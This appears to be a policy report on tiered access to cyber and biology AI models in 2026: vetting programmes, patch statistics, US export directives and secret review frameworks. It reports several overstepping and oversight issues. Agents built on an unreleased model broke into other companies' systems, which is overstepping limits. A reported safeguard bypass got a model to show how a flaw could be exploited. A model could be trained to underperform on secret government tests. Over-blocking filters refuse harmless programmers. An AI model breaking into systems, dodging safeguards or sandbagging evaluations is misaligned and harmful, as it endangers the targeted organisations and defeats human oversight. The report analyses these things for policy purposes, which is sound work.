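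Willison (2026) reports in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* that individual applicants photograph a government-issued identity document, which a company called Persona processes. OpenAI's ordinary models then refuse fewer security requests from approved applicants. These users still may not steal data, create malware or test systems without permission, and automated classifiers watch for signs of such activity.

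Users who need more can apply for a higher tier. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced these tiers in April, along with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer requests and can analyse compiled programs without their source code, which analysts do to study malware. OpenAI offered the model first to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. It warned that they might not be able to use the model with "zero data retention", an arrangement under which OpenAI keeps no record of a customer's requests, because OpenAI would then have little chance of noticing misuse.

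In May OpenAI gave a small group a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, which differed from GPT-5.5 mainly in refusing less. The full version followed in June and was also more skilled. In one test, it turned known flaws into working attacks 39.5% of the time, compared with 25.95% for GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026). The top tier therefore gives defenders extra ability as well as fewer refusals, which are the main benefit of the lower tier.

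Higher tiers also come with more duties. TechInformed reports that OpenAI's action plan of April 2026 lists legal declarations, basic security measures, abuse reporting and monitoring. If OpenAI detects abuse, it can reduce a user's quota, move them to a lower tier or remove them.

An identity check makes users easier to trace but doesn't reveal what they intend to do, and a criminal might pass it with someone else's documents. The lowest tier therefore depends heavily on monitoring.

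### Anthropic's Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April with 11 other organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). After the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $125 per million output tokens.

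In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also got access.

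A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, while Glasswing partners could use Claude Mythos 5, which had its cybersecurity safeguards lifted. In Fable 5, separate AI systems check each request. If they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and that the checks sometimes catch harmless requests.

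Tiered access works only if outsiders can't get past the safeguards. Bug bounty participants spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats all the safeguards, and found none, but AISI made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thinks preventing such jailbreaks completely is probably impossible, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch them before people use them widely.

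In October, after the summer's government-ordered suspension of both models, Anthropic replaced selection by invitation with three tiers that security professionals can apply for. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets these terms:

| Tier | Who can apply | Permitted work | Most users per organisation | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking whether a flaw is real | No default limit | Two days |
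| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised test attacks and writing the tools for them | 75 | Two weeks, but longer at present |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | 25 | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

Individuals applying for Defense Access show photo identification and describe their security work. A company applying for Red Team Access needs stronger evidence, such as professional accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw. Such evidence is harder to fake than an identity document, but it favours established firms. Anthropic lets smaller firms use other evidence, including certified staff and a recent client reference.

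### Wide verification or narrow invitation?

OpenAI wrote in April that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted access to depend on objective, increasingly automated checks, so that a small water company could qualify as well as a large technology firm. It also argued that attackers were already using existing models, so defenders could not wait for a select group to finish.

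Anthropic started with a narrow release because it judged that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos Preview safely. It chose partners whose software many others use, because one fix by such a partner protects all its users. This makes good use of limited places, but it doesn't help with a hospital's badly configured network or old software that only one utility runs.

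The companies also restricted different things. OpenAI's lower tier covered models that the public could already use with safeguards, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview had no public version. But OpenAI restricted its most permissive models too. By October, Anthropic was accepting individuals and OpenAI had its own tiers, so the programmes had become much more alike.

Neither approach fully solves the problem Hugging Face had in July, when closed models refused to help it investigate an attack. Anthropic's Defense Access now covers such work, but a two-day wait is long during an attack, so defenders need to enrol beforehand. They may also have to let the developer keep their data, which can include stolen passwords and details of unpatched security flaws.

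### How access differs in biology

OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, on 16 April 2026. Its first customers included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) notes that more than 100 scientists had called for tighter controls on the sensitive biological data that developers use to train AI.

OpenAI vets institutions for access to GPT‑Rosalind, so individuals cannot get in with an identity document alone. According to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), an organisation must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have rules and oversight to prevent misuse, and limit access to approved users in a secure environment. Only American organisations could apply at first, but OpenAI opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September.

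Anthropic was also cautious. It had Opus 4.8 answer most biology and chemistry questions put to Fable 5, and planned to let a small number of researchers use Fable 5 without those safeguards. One of its tests shows why beneficial and harmful uses are hard to separate. Mythos-class models were better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. Researchers need this skill to design gene therapies, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

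A security tester can show that a system's owner has authorised an attack on it. Biology has no close equivalent, which may be why OpenAI looks at the institution's oversight. The admitted users also differ. Glasswing partners repair the weaknesses that Mythos Preview finds, whereas most work with GPT-Rosalind is ordinary medical research that does not protect anyone against an engineered virus.

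A head start of several months is also too short to produce a new treatment, since OpenAI says it usually takes 10 to 15 years to go from identifying a drug's target to US approval. Restrictions on biology models therefore have to keep dangerous skills from malicious people for years, or for long enough to introduce quicker measures such as screening DNA orders.

### How many flaws did defenders fix?

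Both programmes helped people find flaws much faster than they could repair them. The figures below cover different kinds of software and levels of severity, so they don't show which company did better.

| Effort | Found | Passed on to maintainers | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing partners, mostly in their own software, by 22 May | More than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws | Mostly unnecessary | No total published |
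| Anthropic's scan of open-source software, by 22 May | 6,202 flaws that the model rated high or critical | 530 | 75 |
| The same scan after nearly five months, all severities | 26,153 | About 2,500 | 202 or 421, depending on the source |
| OpenAI's Patch the Planet, latest count | 858 | 263 patches written | 143 patches accepted |

The partners' results are the most encouraging. Anthropic's May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time, but it had repaired many flaws before an equally capable open model was available. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical in severity.

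Open-source projects were slower. Before reporting a flaw, Anthropic or an outside security firm usually reproduced it and checked whether somebody had already fixed it. Of 1,752 serious-looking findings they assessed, 1,587 were real and 1,094 were as serious as the model had rated them. Some maintainers, the people who look after a project's code, were so overloaded that they asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

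Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, which seems fast given that only 75 of 530 reported flaws had been patched. If the average covers only flaws already patched, it leaves out the slowest cases and will rise as those are fixed. It also excludes the time before Anthropic reported a flaw and the time users took to install the patch.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details. He also denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models, though he gave no figures. Anthropic answered the first point in its own update, citing the long-standing convention that researchers publish a flaw 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner, because publishing earlier would help attackers. This is a good reason for secrecy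 about individual flaws, but it means outsiders cannot check the programme's main results during the months when a head start matters most.

In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, written for the security company VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) later examined Anthropic's public ledger and found more problems. The ledger listed 202 fixed flaws, while Anthropic's dashboard gave 421. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Maintainers had also fixed 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them. Garrity still considers AI very useful for finding flaws.

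Even by the higher figure, maintainers had fixed under 2% of the scan's findings. Most of the findings had not reached anyone who could fix them. Many of the unfixed ones may be minor or mistaken, so their share may overstate the remaining danger.

OpenAI's Patch the Planet tried to avoid this by sending engineers along with the findings. Security researchers asked each project's maintainers about their priorities, then checked the flaws, removed duplicates and tested patches before passing them on. The maintainers accepted just over half of the patches. In the first week, the researchers filed 64 proposed changes and 51 reports across 19 projects, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). This kind of help is probably more useful to a small project than a longer list of flaws, but it needs scarce experts, and the latest count, in OpenAI's *Daybreak* overview, is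 only 41 projects.

Companies repairing their own code moved fastest, even with public models. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic says these repairs went faster than those from its open-source scan largely because a company can change its own code, while volunteers have to coordinate. Early access to a better model therefore seems to help defenders much more when they have engineers with time to write and install patches.

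### The PHP flaws of October 2026

About 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. In August 2026 the security firm Calif found a flaw in it that would let an attacker run code on a web server without a password. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reports that Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol during an audit that OpenAI funded through Patch the Planet. Calif said it had used only generally available models. Google's security company Wiz independently found the same flaw some weeks later, using models from Google and OpenAI.

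PHP published emergency patches for two critical flaws on 21 October, roughly two to three months after Calif's discovery. European and British agencies had already advised organisations to take systems offline. Many did so as a precaution, and *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the shutdowns aren't evidence that anyone had hacked those sites. The security feed OffSeq reports that attempted attacks began shortly before the patches came out, that some later succeeded, and that millions of servers remained vulnerable.

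Two days after the emergency release, PHP's developers warned of another way attackers could run code on a server. The flaw affected only unusual configurations, so they left the fix for the next routine release, according to The Hacker News' *PHP Warns of Another Unpatched RCE Risk* (2026).

OpenAI saw the case as proof that AI can help defenders find dangerous flaws before criminals do. Calif was more cautious and said its knowledge of PHP's history had mattered more than the model. Both may be right. Defenders found the flaws first and had patches ready before any known large-scale attack. But a second team found the flaws while the first was still waiting for a fix, and criminals could have found them too with the same public models, even if access to a stronger model had been restricted.

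Defenders fared worse with WordPress, which runs about a third of websites. In July a researcher at Searchlight Cyber used an AI experiment costing $25 to find a way to take over WordPress sites. Attackers had already been exploiting one of the flaws involved for two months. After the details became public, several security firms saw attacks on real sites, according to *CSIC Cyber Advisory Chained Vulnerabilities Impacting WordPress Core*, a warning from California's emergency services office (Cal OES).

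Attackers can work backwards from a published patch to the flaw it fixes, as GLM-5.3 did with the Firefox fixes, and exploit that flaw before users install the patch. A defender's head start therefore needs to last until users have installed it, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic controls when they do.

### Five gaps in the programmes

IAPS, which had promoted differential access, argued in a 2026 memo that both programmes focused too much on who could use a model and too little on what happened next. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt identified five gaps in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*. The developers have since responded to all five to some extent.

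To benefit from access, a defender has to connect the model to its own systems and change how its staff work, and many lack the money or skills to do so. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes a sprint in which the company assigned more than 250 people to find and fix its own flaws, which a town's water company can't do. OpenAI has since started a training pilot for local governments and water systems, and its partners sell more than 35 products and services that include its cyber models. Small operators that buy these don't have to run the models themselves, but an attacker who breaks into one provider may be able to reach many of its customers.

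Glasswing's scope was limited at launch because its partners were mostly large technology firms. AI companies also can't see the classified intelligence that would tell them which systems hostile states are targeting. Anthropic's June expansion brought in more infrastructure operators, and OpenAI made access agreements with several governments. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt wanted the US government to go further and run its own effort for software that only federal agencies use, since no outside company is responsible for fixing it.

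Hospitals and utilities are slow to patch because their systems run day and night and can't be shut down for every update. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt proposed tools that would show operators which flaws attackers were using and how to protect systems they couldn't yet patch. Anthropic said in June that it would shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them, and in August it set up a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). The credits pay for AI to write patches, but a maintainer still has to review each one.

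According to the memo, Mythos cost about 25 times as much to run as smaller models. Mythos 5 then came out at less than half the price of Mythos Preview. In September, OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical help in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), with priority for water systems, power companies, local governments and community banks. OpenAI wants defenders to use the subsidised access within six months. Some may then struggle to pay for tools they have come to rely on. Using cheaper models more often, as the memo suggests, would avoid this.

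Every partner with access is another target for someone who wants to steal or misuse the model. Anthropic requires applicants to use multi-factor authentication and replace their access keys at least every seven days, with stricter rules for the higher tiers. These measures reduce the risk from stolen logins, but the number of organisations to protect keeps growing. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to eventually need the most advanced tools.

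The replies are more convincing on price and eligibility than on repair. A developer can lower its prices or admit more customers on its own, but it depends on many overworked people to write and install patches.

### What would show that early access reduced harm?

Counts of discovered flaws don't show whether tiered access gives defenders a real advantage, because attackers might never have found most of those flaws. Anthropic reports that a partner bank used Mythos Preview to help detect and stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. But one case can't show how often the model helps prevent such losses, or whether a public model would have done as well.

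A better measure would be the share of serious flaws that users had patched before an equally capable model became freely available. For Mythos Preview, the natural cut-off is late August, when Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. Anthropic's public figures don't include the total number of patches by partners, and they track patches only until release, not until users install them.

Testers could also run GLM-5.3 on versions of Firefox and other programs from before the Glasswing repairs. If it found many of the flaws that partners had since fixed, the head start would have blocked attacks that criminals could otherwise have carried out. If it found few, the repair totals would overstate the benefit. Running older public models on the same code would show how much of the benefit depended on restricted access.

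The most direct evidence would be fewer successful attacks. Comparing partners with other organisations would be misleading, because partners such as Apple and Google already had much better security than most. Researchers could compare the partners who joined in April with similar ones who joined in June, but serious breaches are rare, so two months may be too short to show a difference. OpenAI could run a better test with its subsidy. If more water companies apply than it can help at once, it could choose the first group by lottery, then compare that group with the companies still waiting on how quickly they repair known flaws and how often attackers get in.

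An assessment of any benefit must also account for misuse by people inside the programmes. Such an assessment would require developers to publish how many vetted accounts they had suspended, how many had caused harm, and how often safeguards still blocked legitimate work. OpenAI's 2026 announcements give the numbers of approved users and fixed flaws, but not the number of users removed.

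## Who should decide who gets access?

In the access programmes of early 2026, developers decided who got access. Anthropic invited its partners, and OpenAI wrote the rules for its own vetting scheme. The US government took over some of these decisions in June. Within four weeks it announced a process for previewing new models, forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and approved the first customers for OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Some people would rather have an independent body make such decisions, as Shevlane suggested in 2022.

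### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It gave several departments 60 days to design a voluntary arrangement for "covered frontier models", which works as follows:

1. Officials develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service, decides how skilled a model must be to count as covered.
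2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on reaches that threshold.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to anyone else.
4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", who get the model early, partly to protect critical infrastructure.

The order does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. Like most executive orders, it creates no legally enforceable rights, so a company can't sue under it if officials choose the partners unfairly. The threshold covers only hacking, although defences take longer to build in biology.

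The 30-day period was a compromise. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), a draft in May allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14. RUSI later asked whether a cyber review needs 30 days or whether that was simply the period both sides could accept, and the earlier proposals suggest the latter.

A developer that stays out faces no penalty under the order. But the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that such a developer may be at a disadvantage when it seeks government contracts or seeks to become a trusted partner itself.

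### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to get an export licence before letting any foreign national use either model. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality at short notice, so it shut both models down for everyone.

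The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The method got the model to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit one. Lutnick gave a broader reason in a letter quoted in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models.

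The two reasons are connected, because a foreign service would need to get past Fable 5's safeguards to use its full hacking abilities. But the Amazon report was weak evidence that anyone could do so. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration of an attack. The tested models included Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, so keeping Fable 5 from foreigners could hardly have denied China that ability. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so others with access to the Amazon report could repeat the test.

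Lutnick may also have had intelligence he could not share. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that his letter gave no specific details of the security concern. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the directive and that the law did not require them to.

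The legal basis was new too. Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends to tell a company privately that it needs a licence. Just Security notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to control exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Unlike exported chips, Anthropic's models stayed on the company's servers. An essay for the Harvard Law Review examines whether a provider exports anything when a person abroad sends a prompt and gets a reply.

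Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which the Commerce Department did not treat remote use of software as an export if the software stayed where it was. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought it lacked that power. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive.

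### How the government lifted the directive

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed the trusted partners on a list to use Mythos 5 again. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also stops harmless requests from programmers more often. The company also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power for official tests.

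These are useful commitments, but Anthropic made them while the government was keeping the company's best products off the market. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes Lutnick's letter of 26 June, which mentions both the safeguards and Anthropic's promise to work with the government on standards for releases. Outsiders can't tell how much of the agreement was necessary for safety and how much Anthropic accepted just to get its models back on the market.

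The episode confirmed Shevlane's claim that a model behind an API gives a government something to regulate. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 worldwide on the day it received the letter, which no government could have achieved if the weights had been published. The episode also confirmed his critics' fear that whoever controls an API can cut off all its users at once, in this case without publishing a reason.

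### The request to limit GPT-5.6

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that, in the same month, the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners at first. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

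OpenAI agreed and released the model on 26 June to about 20 companies. Its announcement said it had shared their names with the government. Sam Altman told his staff more bluntly that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. The administration cleared the model for a broad launch on 8 July.

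The request had no legal force, so OpenAI could in theory have refused. But it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Politico reported that Anthropic had resisted government requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the export controls acted as a threat to every other developer. It is hard to prove that this threat influenced OpenAI, which had its own reasons for caution and had restricted earlier cyber models without a government request. Still, any company planning a launch would have been foolish to ignore the risk.

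### The unpublished framework of August

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline and presented it to large AI companies at the White House on 4 August, but did not publish it. The June order had made the hacking tests and the threshold secret, but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

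What the public knows comes mainly from people who attended the meeting or heard about it. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) gives the most detail:

- A covered model is closed, has state-of-the-art abilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions.
- During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment with a detailed record of who uses it. The framework limits employees' access as well.
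- Officials from several parts of the government carry out the review, with no single office in charge.
- Open models are exempt, and nothing in the framework restricts them after release.

The limit on employees could be valuable because AI companies often use a new model internally long before they sell it, which most earlier proposals overlooked. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, connects this with incidents that summer in which agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model broke into other companies' systems.

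Smaller companies mostly had to guess at the rules. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) cites reporting that the White House generally left small and open-source developers out of its discussions. On 9 September, a coalition of more than 25 organisations asked President Trump to publish the framework, in a letter posted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The coalition accepted that some parts might have to stay secret, but argued that sharing the rest only with the largest companies could help them shape the rules and keep out competitors. The signatories included the left-leaning Center for American Progress as well as Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, which usually favour less regulation.

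The White House had still not released the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

### The case for government control

The best argument for letting a government decide is that it knows things developers don't. A developer can measure how well its model finds software flaws and spot suspicious accounts, but it usually can't see which foreign agencies are trying to get the model or which power grid they plan to attack. Lutnick made a claim of this kind when he warned about military intelligence services.

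Governments also have reasons to keep some tests secret. If developers knew the exact questions, they could train a model to do badly on them to avoid the review. A published list of the skills that worried the NSA might also help attackers. Neither is a reason to hide what kinds of danger a government looks for, how long a review lasts or what happens to a model that crosses the threshold.

Several critics of the administration accept that it needs some power over releases. Anthropic wrote on the day of the directive that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress concedes that the controls on Mythos might have been legitimate. It wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily if he discloses the decision and the company can challenge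 it in court.

But intelligence was of little help in the main technical dispute of June, over how much Fable 5 could do once somebody had got around its safeguards. Anthropic, Amazon and the government's own testers could all examine that. Intelligence might show that a foreign service wanted the model, but a judge could review such evidence in private. The argument for control is therefore consistent with outside review, and it gives little support to letting the department that issues an order be the only one to check it.

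### RUSI's three objections

In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary for RUSI, Louise Marie Hurel is concerned that a few people in Washington and Silicon Valley now settle questions of access as security matters, with little public debate. She does not oppose tiered access or deny that frontier models matter to national security.

Hurel's first objection is **fragmentation**. Each developer has its own access tiers, and governments are adding theirs. The term "trusted partner" doesn't indicate whether somebody may only send prompts to a model or also inspect its internals. Hurel calls it a political designation standing in for a technical one. This makes schemes hard to compare.

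**Exclusion** mainly affects people outside the United States. In June, allied governments and foreign companies lost access to Fable 5 overnight through no fault of their own. Hurel expects such shocks to encourage Europe to build its own models and poorer countries to rely more on open ones, many of them Chinese. Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. Some of her examples, such as Latam-GPT, a Latin American model announced in February, predate the directive, so they show that countries already wanted alternatives. It is too early to know how many more countries the directive persuaded.

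Hurel uses **capture** to mean that governments may gain influence over companies. Without a common standard, each company negotiates alone, and one that needs official goodwill can hardly refuse. Anthropic was in a particularly weak position because the Defense Department had designated it a "supply-chain risk" earlier in the year, after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Private negotiation also makes capture possible in the opposite direction, with large companies influencing the government, which is what the ARI coalition feared.

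Hurel recommends publishing the conditions that trigger a review and the requirements for becoming a trusted partner, starting with a few basic rules and adding formal standards later. A government could do this without revealing any classified test.

### The European Union's published powers

The EU also gives officials access to AI models, but under a law that anyone can read. To evaluate a model under the AI Act, the AI Office can require access through an API or other technical means, including source code. When it requests access, it must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, and set a deadline. Developers that refuse risk a fine, which they can challenge before the EU's Court of Justice.

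The Act's computing threshold for systemic risk is also public, so a company can work out in advance whether its model crosses it. In the United States, a company can find out whether its model is "covered" only by asking the government.

The comparison has limits. The EU's powers let officials inspect a model and, if necessary, restrict it, but they don't create a list of organisations that may use it first. The EU's public threshold is also based on computing power, a poor guide to danger, while the NSA's secret one is based on a direct measure of hacking skill. The Commission has been able to enforce its powers over these models only since August 2026, so there is little experience of how they work in practice.

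### Four tests

A good arrangement should publish its criteria, let people appeal, treat companies equally and cover open models. The table applies these tests to the developers' own programmes, the US government's actions from June to August, the EU's law, and an independent body like the one Google has proposed.

| Who decides | Published criteria | Appeal | Equal treatment of companies | Open models |
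|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Partly: both OpenAI and Anthropic describe who can apply | At most to the developer itself | No: each developer sets its own rules | None |
| US government | No: secret threshold, unpublished framework | None under the June order; lawsuits against export controls | No: an order for Anthropic, a request for OpenAI | Exempt |
| EU | Yes, in law | Yes, in court | Mostly: the same law for all, with some case-by-case decisions | Covered if they pose systemic risk |
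| Independent body | Possible | Depends on its design | Likely among members | Only if their developers join |

Developers have been more open than the US government about their criteria for access. A security firm can read what evidence Anthropic wants for each tier, whereas nobody outside the process knows how officials chose the 20 companies that received GPT-5.6. But a developer can refuse a rival or a critic, who then has no recourse.

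The unequal treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI may have an innocent explanation. Fable 5 was already public when the government heard about the bypass, so officials could no longer quietly ask for a delay to the launch. But without published criteria, neither company can show that officials treated it worse than its competitor, and officials can't show that they treated both fairly. In a more extreme example from the Center for American Progress, the administration could secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the current arrangement has no rule against it.

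Google proposes an independent body, backed by industry and supervised by the federal government, to check voluntary safety audits of frontier models. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese financial outlet Yicai, compares this plan with other companies' positions. OpenAI wants a single set of federal rules to replace state laws, while Anthropic wants mandatory tests and would keep strong state laws until Congress passes something equally strict.

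An independent body would have no product to sell and less reason than a president to punish a company for political disagreements. But it could depend on the large companies that funded it, and it would see classified intelligence only if the government shared it. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would instead put oversight in a civilian framework. Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, argues that this would keep decisions open to public scrutiny.

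Congress could combine these strengths in a law that sets public criteria and a time limit for any restriction, leaves the testing to a civilian agency with access to intelligence, and lets courts hear appeals. Such a law would satisfy the first three tests better than any arrangement the United States has now.

### Why reviewing only closed models weakens the safety case

Review before release matters most for models with downloadable weights, because nobody can recall them. Yet the August framework exempts these models and covers the ones that developers can still fix after release.

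The June order was a response to Mythos Preview. By late August, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 was roughly as good at exploiting software flaws. A closed American model with the same skills might have spent 30 days in a secure facility, but the framework would not have covered an open model, whatever country it came from.

There are good reasons for the exemption. As NTIA argued in 2024, closed models can serve as an early warning. Government testers can also examine an open model once it is public, as AISI and CAISI did with Kimi K3. And a voluntary scheme was unlikely to attract Chinese developers. A source told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026) that the scheme relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", which China doesn't care about. Including open models would therefore have mainly delayed American ones, which the administration wants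 to promote.

These reasons hold only if defenders use the months before an open model catches up. The June order provides one way to do so, a clearinghouse through which government and industry can find software flaws and distribute repairs. It contains nothing similar for biology. If defenders don't do such work in those months, the review will have delayed the closed model's honest customers by up to 30 days, and criminals will still be able to download an equivalent later.

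The exemption may also affect whether companies publish their models' weights, though it is unclear in which direction. A developer in a hurry could avoid the review by publishing its weights. But Nolan found that some open-model companies feared customers would prefer closed models with the government's apparent approval. Some of these companies did not know whether they could submit a model for review.

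In August, officials told the industry that they were considering extending the framework to open models (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*). Developers can't enforce filters or user limits once a model has been downloaded, so officials who found a danger could suggest little except changing the model or withholding its weights. The developer would still make that choice if the review were voluntary, while a compulsory review would be close to the licensing that the June order disclaims.

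### The House chairmen's report on Chinese models

Two Republican committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, found that American companies widely use Chinese open-weight models because the models are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best closed ones. Their joint report, published on 20 November by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China, warned that the United States had no open model to match the Chinese ones on price and performance.

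The companies' own figures show how common such use has become. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that customised Qwen models help Airbnb with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it spent at least $5,000 each, and estimated that replacing one could take six months.

The chairmen compared this with the spread of equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which small American phone networks bought because it was affordable and worked. Removing it later took years and cost taxpayers billions of dollars, as *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) also notes. The comparison is only partly convincing. Airbnb runs its copies on servers in the United States, which the committees agree greatly reduces the risk of sending data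 to China, and a Chinese developer can't switch off or alter a copy Airbnb already has. The model could still contain faults that ordinary tests miss, and Airbnb would depend on the developer for better versions.

The chairmen recommended building American open models and keeping Chinese ones out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. This would protect government systems from hidden faults and reduce dependence on a rival country. It would do very little about misuse, as Amodei had argued in July about a wider ban. The rule would be hard to enforce even among honest companies. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing and had no agreements with them, so the government had no sales records to show who was using the models.
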